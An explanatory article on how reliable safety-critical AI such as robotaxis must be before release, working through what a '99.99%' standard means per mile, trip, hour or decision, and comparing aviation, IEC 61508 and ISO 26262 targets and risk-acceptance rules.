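# How reliable safety-critical AI must be before release, and what a "99.99%" standard would require

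## What is a release threshold, and who sets it?

A release threshold is the level of safety or reliability that a system must be judged to meet before the public may use it. Thresholds matter most for safety-critical AI, meaning AI whose failures can injure or kill people, such as software that drives a car or sets an insulin dose. People often state thresholds as percentages. "99.99% reliability" allows one failure in every 10,000 uses, but the figure means little until someone defines what counts as a failure and a use.

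Self-driving cars are the clearest cases, because at some point a company has to decide to remove the human driver. Motional, a Boston robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, reached that point in Las Vegas in 2026. From March, Uber customers could ride in Motional's cars with a human behind the wheel, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. On December 2 the company removed that person. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that it started with fewer than a dozen cars and kept them to the Strip, downtown and the shopping districts, away from the airport and the highways. Such limits make up a car's operating domain: the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work.

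Motional's *Safety Drives Us* explains that the final authorization came from an internal Safety Review Board made up of department heads. The board relied on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence included simulation, closed-course tests and more than 2.6 million miles of supervised driving on public roads. The board also had to decide whether the residual risk was small enough to accept, since it could not be eliminated. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) defines residual risk as the risk that remains after credible safeguards.

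### From hazard to harm

Engineers use several ordinary words in narrow senses. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Severity is how bad the harm is. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, use the example of a pedestrian to explain how a hazard leads to harm. Any car driving in traffic could hit a pedestrian, and that possibility is a latent hazard. It becomes a hazardous event only if the car misbehaves, say by braking too little, while a pedestrian is near. Harm follows if nothing then prevents the collision. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the car misbehaves, how much of its time it spends where misbehavior could hurt someone, and how often a person or backup system can still prevent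 the collision.

An example with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose a car brakes too little once in 100,000 miles, a pedestrian is in its path on one in 50 of those occasions, and the pedestrian or a backup brake prevents nine out of ten collisions. The car then hits a pedestrian about once in 50 million miles. If the company keeps the car off streets with crowded crossings, and a pedestrian is then in its path on only one occasion in 500, the rate falls to once in 500 million miles without any change to the software. A company can therefore reduce risk by shrinking the operating domain, as Motional did when it left out the highways.

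In the main car-safety standard, exposure means how often a car is in a particular risky situation. In discussions of release, it more often means the total amount of use, in miles, hours or tasks, over which failures can occur. A safer system can still produce more accidents if it is used more. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, had three times as many accidents in Los Angeles in one year as in the year before, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Accidents rose because the company had put more cars on the road.

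### Reliable systems can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a system works without a defined failure over a stated unit of use, such as a mile, an hour or a task. The failure rate is the expected number of defined failures per unit of use. Both depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The California DMV collects reports of incidents in which a safety driver took control of a test car because of a technical failure or some other concern. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Motional reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an "at-fault incident". The same car could do badly on takeovers but well on at-fault incidents, because a count of takeovers can include many moments that would have hurt nobody, and a count of at-fault incidents leaves out every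 crash for which the other driver was to blame.

A system can also be dangerous when none of its parts has failed. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive at speed into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone. Neither explanation involves a broken part. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes a similar incident that April, in which an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. Engineers call such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency, to distinguish it from an electrical or electronic failure. A reliability figure that counted only component faults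 would miss both cases.

A car can also be unreliable but safe. Motional's cars monitor their own components, and when a serious fault appears they brake or pull over to a safe stop. A car that did this every day would be an unreliable taxi, but it might injure almost nobody. Suppose one car fails once in 10,000 rides and half of its failures injure someone, which makes one injury in 20,000 rides. A second car fails 100 times as often, once in 100 rides, but it fails by stopping at the curb, and only one stop in 10,000 leads to an injury. The second car therefore causes one injury in a million rides, a fiftieth of the first car's rate.

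That comparison assumes that stopping is nearly harmless, but the harm depends on where the car stops. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars shut down in San Francisco during a power outage. A car that stops in a junction during a blackout may block an ambulance.

The same distinction applies to safety features. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) separates the probability that a safety function performs as specified from the amount of risk it removes. An emergency brake that always engages, but too late to reduce speed much, is reliable but removes little risk. The paper cites an earlier criticism that transport safety standards have paid more attention to reliability than to risk reduction.

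### Acting, assisting and advising

The consequences of a failure also depend on who can catch it. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within its operating domain without human supervision. Driver assistance steers or brakes while a human driver remains responsible and must supervise. Other systems, such as a lane-departure alarm or a program that flags suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist, only warn or advise. These systems can fail by missing something or raising a false alarm, but they cause harm only through what the human then does or doesn't do.

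The distinction matters for thresholds because driver assistance already had a standard. Salem and colleagues observe that as long as the driver could overrule the system, the abilities of a human driver served as a proxy for the risk that society accepts. That proxy is lost when the driver is removed. They write that for automated driving, neither a reasonable level of risk nor a common understanding of how to reach one exists.

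A system can still count as autonomous with some human involvement. Motional's remote staff can suggest that a car avoid a certain road, but they cannot drive it, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. The car must therefore be safe enough on its own.

### Actual safety, confidence and the required level

Arguments about release tend to mix three questions: how safe a system is, how sure anyone can be of that, and how safe it ought to be. Because these questions are separate, statements that seem to conflict can all be true, as in a California dispute in November 2026. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from all California freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times,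 reporting the ban, described Waymo's cars as relatively safe.

A system's actual safety depends on the conditions it operates in, and nobody observes it directly. A system can be safe on average but unsafe in one setting. For example, a car with a low overall crash rate can still endanger a road crew.

Confidence describes how strong the evidence is. Motional's 2 million miles without an at-fault incident are encouraging, but a car that averaged one crash every 3 million miles would have about an even chance of driving that far without one. A confidence level is how often the statistical method would give a correct bound on the crash rate if someone repeated the test many times. More miles can raise confidence without making the car safer. Confidence can also fall when a repair does not hold. Waymo's November incidents came after it had made corrections for similar ones in May, CBS News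 reports, and the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Somebody has to choose the required level of reliability, because test data cannot determine how much risk people should bear or what they should get in return. Nolte and colleagues distinguish an absolute notion of safety, in which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, in which a sufficiently low risk is. Dictionaries and everyday speech tend to use the absolute notion, while engineers nearly always use the relative one. The absolute notion is unworkable on open roads, since developers cannot foresee every situation and a car cautious enough to avoid all risk would hardly move. The European and United Nations rules for automated cars take the relative view, treating risk as unreasonable when it is higher overall than with a competent and careful human driver.

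### Who decides

In the United States, the company makes much of the release decision. TÜV SÜD's *AV Permit for Motional*, a 2021 announcement from the German testing firm, noted that no US statute required an outside assessment before driverless testing. Motional volunteered for one, which lasted 18 months. TÜV SÜD also assessed Motional's safety case program before the company's 2026 launch. Business partners can impose their own checks too. Uber reviews a robotaxi company's safety program before it lets the cars onto its network.

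Standards bodies influence how companies argue that their products are safe more than how safe those products must be. UL 4600, the main basis of Motional's safety case, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, has engineers classify hazardous events by severity, exposure and controllability, and prescribes measures to match. Salem and colleagues point out that it does not state the level of risk those measures should achieve.

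Medical regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration must authorize many devices before anyone may sell them. US carmakers certify their own models as meeting federal safety standards, whereas in Europe an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on the market. Under the European rules for automated driving, however, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the evidence must meet before anyone accepts the residual risk. The authority then examines the case the manufacturer has built around those criteria.

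American companies do sometimes need permission first. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, needed federal approval before it could charge for rides, and still needed state and local consent after that. The head of the federal road safety agency said at the time that the agency was still creating performance requirements for automated vehicles. California runs its own permit system, and its DMV imposed the freeway ban by modifying Waymo's deployment permit.

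Other decisions come after release, through recalls, restrictions and lawsuits. A recall can begin inside the company. Waymo's Field Safety Committee was reviewing the construction-zone events in April, two months before the June recall. After the freeway ban, Waymo filed two more recalls with the federal agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Later still, a court may find a design defective, which in effect means ruling that the product fell short of the required level. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to set their own thresholds higher beforehand.

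### Prove it first, or release and learn

Views on where the threshold should lie range between two positions. One, which might be called demonstrated safety before release, is that a developer should show that a system meets the required level before the public bears the risk. The other, iterative release, is that a developer should let a limited number of people use the system under restrictions, study what happens, and widen access as the results allow. Semafor presented two related opinions after a Waymo car allegedly killed a cat in San Francisco. Its columnist argued that in many situations AI has to be perfect, while the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found in 2017 that waiting for perfect self-driving cars harms people. The columnist, though, was mainly describing what customers will tolerate rather than what they should accept.

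Both camps can accept staged release, in which exposure grows in steps and each step must produce good enough results to permit the next. *From the road* (2026) describes Waymo's stages in a new city. The company starts with a specialist in the car, then carries only its own employees without one, and later admits the public. The camps disagree about how much a company must know before members of the public ride in the car or cross the street in front of it. The federal approval for Zoox lets the company deploy up to 2,500 cars over two years while it works to prove that they are safe. California's order requires Waymo to provide that proof before its driverless cars may return to the freeway.

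## What would "99.99%" mean in practice?

However much proof people want before release, they need a required level of reliability that someone can check. A 99.99% standard provides one only if it specifies the unit of use, the kind of failure and the conditions. Depending on these, the same figure can describe a car that crashes about as often as a human driver or one that crashes thousands of times as often.

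Engineers call 99.99% "four nines". Each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten, so six nines mean one failure in a million uses.

### Miles, trips, hours and decisions

If reliability is measured per mile, a car that works on 99.99% of miles fails once in 10,000 miles, or 100 times per million. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in four cities, and 1.28 comparable crashes per million for Waymo's driverless cars there. If every failure of the 99.99% car were a crash of that kind, it would crash about 25 times as often as the human drivers and 78 times as often as Waymo's cars.

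The table repeats the calculation for other units, assuming a ten-mile trip, an average city speed of 20 mph and 100 driving decisions per mile. Every failure again counts as a police-reported crash.

| 99.99% per... | Miles between failures | Failures per million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| decision | 100 | 10,000 | about 2,500 |
| mile | 10,000 | 100 | about 25 |
| trip | 100,000 | 10 | about 2.5 |
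| hour | 200,000 | 5 | about 1.2 |

A company that promises 99.99% per hour is therefore promising 20 times fewer failures than one that promises 99.99% per mile.

Reliability calculated from real accident figures also depends on the unit. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) divides the 252.8 billion kilometers people drove on German motorways in 2019 by the 19,980 collisions with severe or fatal injuries. At an assumed average speed of 100 km/h, that is one such collision in about 130,000 hours. These drivers were therefore reliable to five nines per hour and seven nines per kilometer. A car that was 99.99% reliable per hour would have severe collisions about 13 times as often as they did.

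Counting nines is also a coarse way to measure reliability. In the IIHS figures, human drivers complete 99.99959% of miles without a police-reported crash, and Waymo's cars complete 99.99987%. Both rates have five nines, although Waymo's cars crash 68% less often.

### Which failures, and where

Waymo's failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In about 50 million driverless miles, its cars had 372 crashes that appear in federal reports (7.4 per million miles), many of them trivial. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would, or possibly would, have reported 64 of these to the police (1.28 per million miles). Fourteen of the 64 involved a known injury (0.28 per million miles), and none involved a death.

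The human figure of 4.06 leaves out unreported crashes, which are around half of all crashes according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so comparing it with Waymo's 7.4 makes Waymo's cars wrongly appear nearly twice as dangerous as people. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses a much higher estimate that includes minor crashes, in which human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco crash once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles. By that estimate, a car that drove 99.99% of its miles without a crash would crash only about one and a half times as often as a human. The paper criticizes the estimate's assumptions for making ride-hail drivers look worse than they are.

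Crash rates also depend on how crashes are counted. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, roughly half the figure for the four cities. Part of the gap arises because the national figure counts a collision between two cars once, while the IIHS study counts it twice, once for each car. Counting each car separately suits a question about how often one car crashes.

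If a failure means a death, matching human drivers requires several more nines than 99.99%. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which corresponds to 99.9999989% reliability per mile, and the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. A car that was 99.99% reliable per mile would kill someone about once every 10,000 miles, roughly 9,000 times the 2013 rate.

The comparison also depends on the city. Human drivers had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix but 2.40 in San Francisco, so a car that avoided such crashes on 99.99% of miles would crash about 22 times as often as human drivers in Phoenix and 42 times as often in San Francisco. Some of the difference between the cities may come from reporting rules, since Arizona requires a police report for $300 of damage and California for $1,000.

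Conditions also vary within a city. Suppose a car fails once in a million miles on ordinary streets and once in 1,000 miles in construction zones, where it does 1% of its driving. Overall, it fails about 11 times per million miles, which is well above 99.99% reliability per mile, but road crews are exposed to a car that is only 99.9% reliable per mile. Applying the threshold to each condition separately would catch the problem.

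### From failures to casualties

A threshold also has to account for the share of failures that cause harm. A car that fails once in 10,000 miles would match the 2013 death rate if about one failure in 9,000 killed someone. That is plausible if "failure" means pulling over to wait for help, but not if it means a police-reported crash, because about one in 184 such crashes by human drivers in the IIHS data involved a death.

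Engineers can do the same calculation backwards to find how often a part may fail. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) starts from a target of one fatal crash in 5 billion miles, based on the safety of commercial aviation, and divides the permitted risk among the car's systems. It also notes that some failures lead only to a lane departure or a minor crash. If one failure in 1,000 were fatal, for example, the car could fail once in 5 million miles and still meet the target. If one in ten were fatal, it could fail only once in 500 million miles.

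The number of failures also depends on how far a fleet drives. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, and Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 without a safety monitor on board by July, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). At 99.99% reliability per mile, Waymo's cars would have failed 22,000 times over that distance and Tesla's 38 times. At Waymo's measured crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 280 crashes and Tesla's, on average, half a crash. Tesla's statement that its unsupervised cars have had no notable incidents is therefore weak evidence about their incident rate.

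Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If every car were 99.99% reliable per mile, there would be 320 million failures a year, compared with roughly 6.7 million police-reported crashes now.

### Chains of steps

Many tasks succeed only if every step does. If each step works with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99.99% reliability per step, a task succeeds about 99% of the time if it has 100 steps, 90.5% if it has 1,000, and 37% if it has 10,000.

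For a 100-step task to succeed 99.99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9999% of the time. Every tenfold increase in the number of steps requires roughly one more nine of reliability per step. This is why a supplier's figure for a component or a single decision can look far better than the product feels to a customer who needs hundreds of decisions in a row to go right.

The formula assumes that nothing corrects a mistake before it spoils the task, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose a check catches 99% of bad steps in time to repeat them successfully. The rate of uncorrected errors drops from one in 10,000 to one in a million, just as it would if the steps themselves produced 100 times fewer errors, and the 1,000-step task now succeeds 99.9% of the time.

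The steps may not fail independently either. If a camera misreads scenes only in low sun, its errors will cluster in a few evening trips. More trips will then finish without any error than the formula predicts, but each bad trip will contain several errors, and a check that relies on the same camera may miss them all.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

An automatic emergency brake can fail by missing an emergency or by braking when there is none. Its sensitivity is the share of real emergencies in which it brakes, and its specificity is the share of harmless situations in which it does not brake. A claim of "99.99% accuracy" could refer to either measure or to a blend of the two.

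Suppose the brake catches 99.99% of emergencies and correctly ignores 99.99% of harmless situations, and one situation in 100,000 is an emergency. In 10 million situations there will be 100 emergencies, and the brake will almost certainly catch all of them. It will also act in 0.01% of the 9,999,900 harmless situations, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. About ten in every eleven alarms will therefore be false, despite the low error rates, because harmless situations far outnumber emergencies.

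A single accuracy score that combines missed emergencies and false alarms is even more misleading. A brake that never engaged would save nobody, yet it would be right in 99.999% of those situations, compared with 99.99% for the working brake. Raising the working brake's specificity to 99.9999% would cut its false alarms to about ten, so that only one alarm in eleven was false.

The choice of unit matters here too. If the software checks the road ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. A specificity of 99.99% per check would then allow three or four false alarms in every hour of driving, unless the software required several checks to agree before braking.

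Assistive features therefore face two thresholds, one for missed emergencies and one for false alarms. A missed emergency leaves drivers about as safe as they would have been without the feature, unless they have started to rely on it. A false alarm creates a new danger, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind. Drivers who get ten false alarms for each real one may also learn to ignore the warning or switch it off, and then its sensitivity no longer helps them. Designers can trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence the system needs before it acts, so a company held to only one threshold could usually meet it by letting the other error become more common.

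### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and reaching 99% adds the second. Karpathy called this process a march of nines. He recalled a flawless ride in a Waymo prototype around 2014, which made the technology look almost finished. He guessed that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, and said that more remained.

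On that view, progress depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety*, a discussion on an investors' forum, begins with Tesla owners who say that the company's driver assistance works 99% of the time and so must be close to full autonomy. The opening post assumes that human drivers have six nines per mile, or one incident per million miles, and supposes that Tesla's system has four, or one per 10,000. Measured by miles between incidents, the system is then only 1% of the way to the human level, but if each nine takes equal work, it is two thirds of the way there.

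Karpathy was giving an impression from experience, and he didn't say what unit his nines referred to. There is also reason to expect later nines to take more work, because a better car makes fewer mistakes for engineers to learn from. At four nines per mile, a test fleet has one failure every 10,000 miles, and at six nines it has to drive 100 times as far to find one.

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a standard model of reliability growth, in which the failure rate falls as a power of the miles driven. The required mileage is (α × *s* ÷ target rate) to the power 1/β, where α reflects the failure rate at the start, *s* is the average number of deaths in a fatal failure, and β describes how quickly the developer learns. Each extra nine multiplies the total mileage by 100 if β is 0.5 and by about 2,000 if β is 0.3. In the paper's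 example, a target of one in 100 million takes 4 trillion miles if β is 0.5, which is more than all Americans drive in a year, and 10²¹ miles if β is 0.3.

According to the paper, β can also rise as a program matures. Simulation can replace some road miles, and a larger fleet can drive the rest sooner. Each nine could therefore take equal work, but only if developers keep finding ways to get more out of each mile, and Karpathy's rule gives no reason to assume they will.

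Elon Musk used the same phrase on Tesla's July earnings call (Tesla, 2026). When an analyst asked what would make the company expand its robotaxi fleet faster, Musk replied that the march of nines was the only real constraint, and that "ideally, you want 99.999999% reliable". He didn't specify a unit or say what counts as a failure, so the figure could mean very different things. If he meant crashes per mile, eight nines would be one crash in 100 million miles, about 400 times better than the human drivers in the IIHS study. If he meant deaths per mile, it would be roughly what American drivers already achieve. Over 3.2 trillion miles a year, it would allow 32,000 deaths, which is within the range of 30,000 to 40,000 that Musk gave earlier in the call for the current toll.

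### How reliable are people?

Alyssa Vance had made the case for a very high bar some years earlier. Writing on the forum LessWrong as alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance asked why self-driving cars had disappointed while other kinds of AI raced ahead. The proposed answer was that researchers usually score AI on its average performance, whereas a car has to match humans in the worst case. Top models reached about 99.9% on a simple test of reading handwritten digits, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had got to about 99.997% with a text generator that it had worked to make reliable. Human drivers, by contrast, have about one fatal accident in 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines. (The post prints eleven, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

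Vance found similar figures for guns and air travel. Americans buy around 10 billion rounds of ammunition a year and have about 500 accidental gun deaths, or one per 20 million rounds. Before the pandemic, airlines flew about 40 million commercial flights a year, with a handful of fatal crashes. Vance called the numbers rough but was confident that any reasonable calculation would put humans many orders of magnitude ahead.

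Several readers objected to the comparison. Ivan Vendrov replied that classifying things accurately is different from reliably avoiding catastrophe. People may well be worse than software at identifying an image in under a second, he argued, but a driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down. Similarly, a digit reader could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images, and Vendrov thought existing networks could then reach six or seven nines of accuracy on the rest. Another commenter, Ash Gray, doubted that this would be easy, but after some discussion accepted the claim for handwritten digits, though not for more complicated tasks.

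A commenter called ArthurB objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since they can correct most bad decisions with another decision. This is a strong point because the ten nines depend partly on the assumed number of decisions. With one decision per mile, the same death rate gives eight nines, and with 10,000 it gives twelve. If drivers got one decision in 1,000 wrong at 100 decisions per mile, they would make about 10 million errors for every death. Nearly all of those errors would be harmless because the driver recovered, someone else reacted, or the road was wide enough. Other commenters gave some of the credit to the engineers who designed the roads and cars.

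Evidence since 2022 supports the objectors on this point. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers without needing 99.99999999% reliability on every judgment. A self-driving system checks the same scene many times and can brake when its readings disagree, so the whole system can be far more reliable than any one reading. Death rates are harder to compare because, at the human rate in those four cities, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included only about one fatal crash, so having none is not surprising.

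Vance's distinction between average and worst-case performance holds up better. The post ends with the worry that engineers might build AI that is almost always safe but fails catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Slowing down when uncertainty is high helps only if the system can detect when its uncertainty should be high, and Waymo's cars may not have recognized the construction zones that led to the June recall.

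## How do other fields set targets for rare catastrophic failures?

Aviation, industrial control and medicine had release thresholds long before anyone built a driverless car. They set stricter limits for more serious failures rather than applying a single reliability figure to every failure, and they mostly avoid giving software a failure rate.

### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Civil aviation's best-known target is that a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A failure condition is a dangerous state caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all steering in flight. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to the certification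 of Concorde in the 1960s.

British regulators began with the accident record of the time, which they put at about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that the design of the airplane's systems accounted for roughly 10% of these, so all system failures together should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analyzing every hazard on the airplane and adding up the results, which they found impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

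10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted this reasoning in 1982, and the number has not changed since. Two of the three inputs used to calculate it were rough estimates. An airplane with 300 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the target for each one and still have three times the intended total risk.

The FAA warns in the circular that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and a hypothetical fleet shows why. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they log 75 million hours. A condition at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that fleet. A hundred such conditions would together cause seven or eight accidents on average. The FAA keeps the figures because airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it attributes that record to the whole method rather than to the figures.

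The other main part of the method is fail-safe design. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and no single failure may be catastrophic. Suppose two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from something the computers share, such as a power supply, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, so the manufacturer cannot simply multiply their probabilities.

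A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Where designers cannot avoid this, the FAA accepts a limit on how long the fault may stay hidden. The failure rate multiplied by the time between checks should not exceed one in 1,000, so a backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

### Worse failures must be rarer

The one-in-a-billion figure is the strictest row of a table that matches severity to probability.

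| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ |

Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. A system that was 99.99% reliable per flight hour would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is acceptable only if its failures are minor or harmless. For cars, the same standard would be needlessly strict if the failure were only a wrong turn.

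If a failure can happen only during one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA also requires manufacturers to apply the limit to each flight, so that averaging over hours of cruising does not understate the risk.

The International Federation of Airworthiness, an aviation safety association, reports that Europe's regulator plans to extend the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

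### Why software gets a level of rigor instead

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can measure how often that happens. A software error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Testers would have to try every state of the system to find all such errors, and the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems.

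It therefore asks for development assurance, planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous the work must be. Under DO-178, the software standard that the FAA recognizes, developers of the most critical programs must show, among other things, that their tests exercise every condition in every decision and that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Passing earns the program an assurance level, but nobody has measured its failure rate. This kind of test also reveals much less about a neural network, whose behavior depends on millions of numerical weights rather than on decisions a programmer wrote.

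The FAA also does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. If pilots can recognize a warning and responding to it does not overload them, a safety analysis may assume that they respond correctly.

### What the integrity levels promise

Factories, power plants and railways use a similar mix of numerical targets and rigor. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that operates continuously, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

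For functions that act only in rare emergencies, such as a valve that shuts down a chemical reactor, the standard limits the chance of failure each time they are needed. For these functions, SIL 4, the highest level, begins at one failure in 10,000 uses, or 99.99% reliability. That figure is demanding here because the emergencies are so rare. If the reactor needs the valve once a year, a valve that works 99.99% of the time fails to prevent an accident about once in 10,000 years.

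Carmakers use a descendant of this standard, ISO 26262, whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D. Engineers score each hazardous event from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for how often the car is in the relevant situation, and 1 to 3 for how hard the event is to control. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sudden, uncommanded swerve at highway speed would score 10. Removing the driver tends to raise scores because nobody in the car can intervene, although other road users may still get out of the way.

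The target for ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. For ASIL B and C it is fewer than 10⁻⁷, and ASIL A has no hourly target. In both standards, the hourly targets cover random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out. For software errors and design mistakes, the standards prescribe development methods, much as aviation does.

An ASIL D label applies to one safety goal, such as preventing uncommanded steering, and to the parts that serve it. A car has many such goals, so the label doesn't mean, as people sometimes assume, that a whole car makes a dangerous error less than once in 100 million hours. At 20 mph, that rate would be one error in 2 billion miles, more than 20 times as far as Americans drive between road deaths. The hourly target also doesn't cover mistakes in the software's driving decisions, so a processor that meets ASIL D can run software that treats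 a closed lane as open. Salem and colleagues add that the levels combine reliability with risk reduction, which IEC 61508 keeps separate.

### When nothing breaks

Another standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, such as mistaking a closed lane for an open one. Nolte and colleagues divide these into two types. In one, the developers specified the wrong behavior or overlooked a situation, and in the other, the system lacks the technical ability to do what they specified. Waymo's June recall notice included one possible explanation of each type.

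ISO 21448 requires developers to look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behavior, such as glare or an unusual road layout, then improve the system or restrict its operating domain and test it again. They must also use varied simulation and road driving to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard requires a criterion for acceptable risk but lets the developer choose it.

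The JRC, the European Commission's research service, describes one way to make a strict criterion easier to check. If a car hits a pedestrian only when its camera and its radar both miss the person, engineers can test each sensor against a looser target. Two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million if their errors are independent. They may not be, for the same reason as in aviation. Heavy rain may degrade both sensors at once, and a mistake in the software that combines their readings would make both ineffective.

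### Three rules for choosing the number

None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes three rules for deciding that.

The first, which is central to British safety law, is to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. A company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that members of the public should not face a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year from an industrial activity, and that a risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the duty to keep reducing risk applies in full.

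French railways developed the second rule, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The new system may be worse in some respects if it is better in others. For automated driving, many engineers call a version of this rule a positive risk balance, meaning that the system must cause less harm overall than human driving. Whether a system meets this standard depends on which human drivers it is compared with.

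The third rule, which comes from Germany, is based on the risk of death that people already face. Its baseline is the death rate of children between about 5 and 15, the age group with the lowest rate, at roughly two deaths per 10,000 people a year. Each person is assumed to be exposed to about 20 technical systems, so a new system may add no more than a twentieth of the baseline, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

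The rules give very different results when applied to American roads. Crashes kill 30,000 to 40,000 people a year, or about one American in 10,000. Driverless cars with the same death rate would just satisfy the second rule. Their risk would be at the upper limit of what the British regulator suggests the public should tolerate, so their makers would still have to adopt every reasonable improvement. It would be about ten times the third rule's limit.

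Each rule has a weakness. Requiring a system to match its predecessor carries over whatever risk people accepted before. The mortality rule ignores benefits, so it could block a driverless car that would save tens of thousands of lives by replacing worse drivers. The British rule weighs cost against benefit, but somebody has to decide what a life is worth and when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. For driverless cars, combining the predecessor rule with the British duty to keep improving seems the most defensible choice, since neither alone both prevents a decline in safety and requires further improvement.

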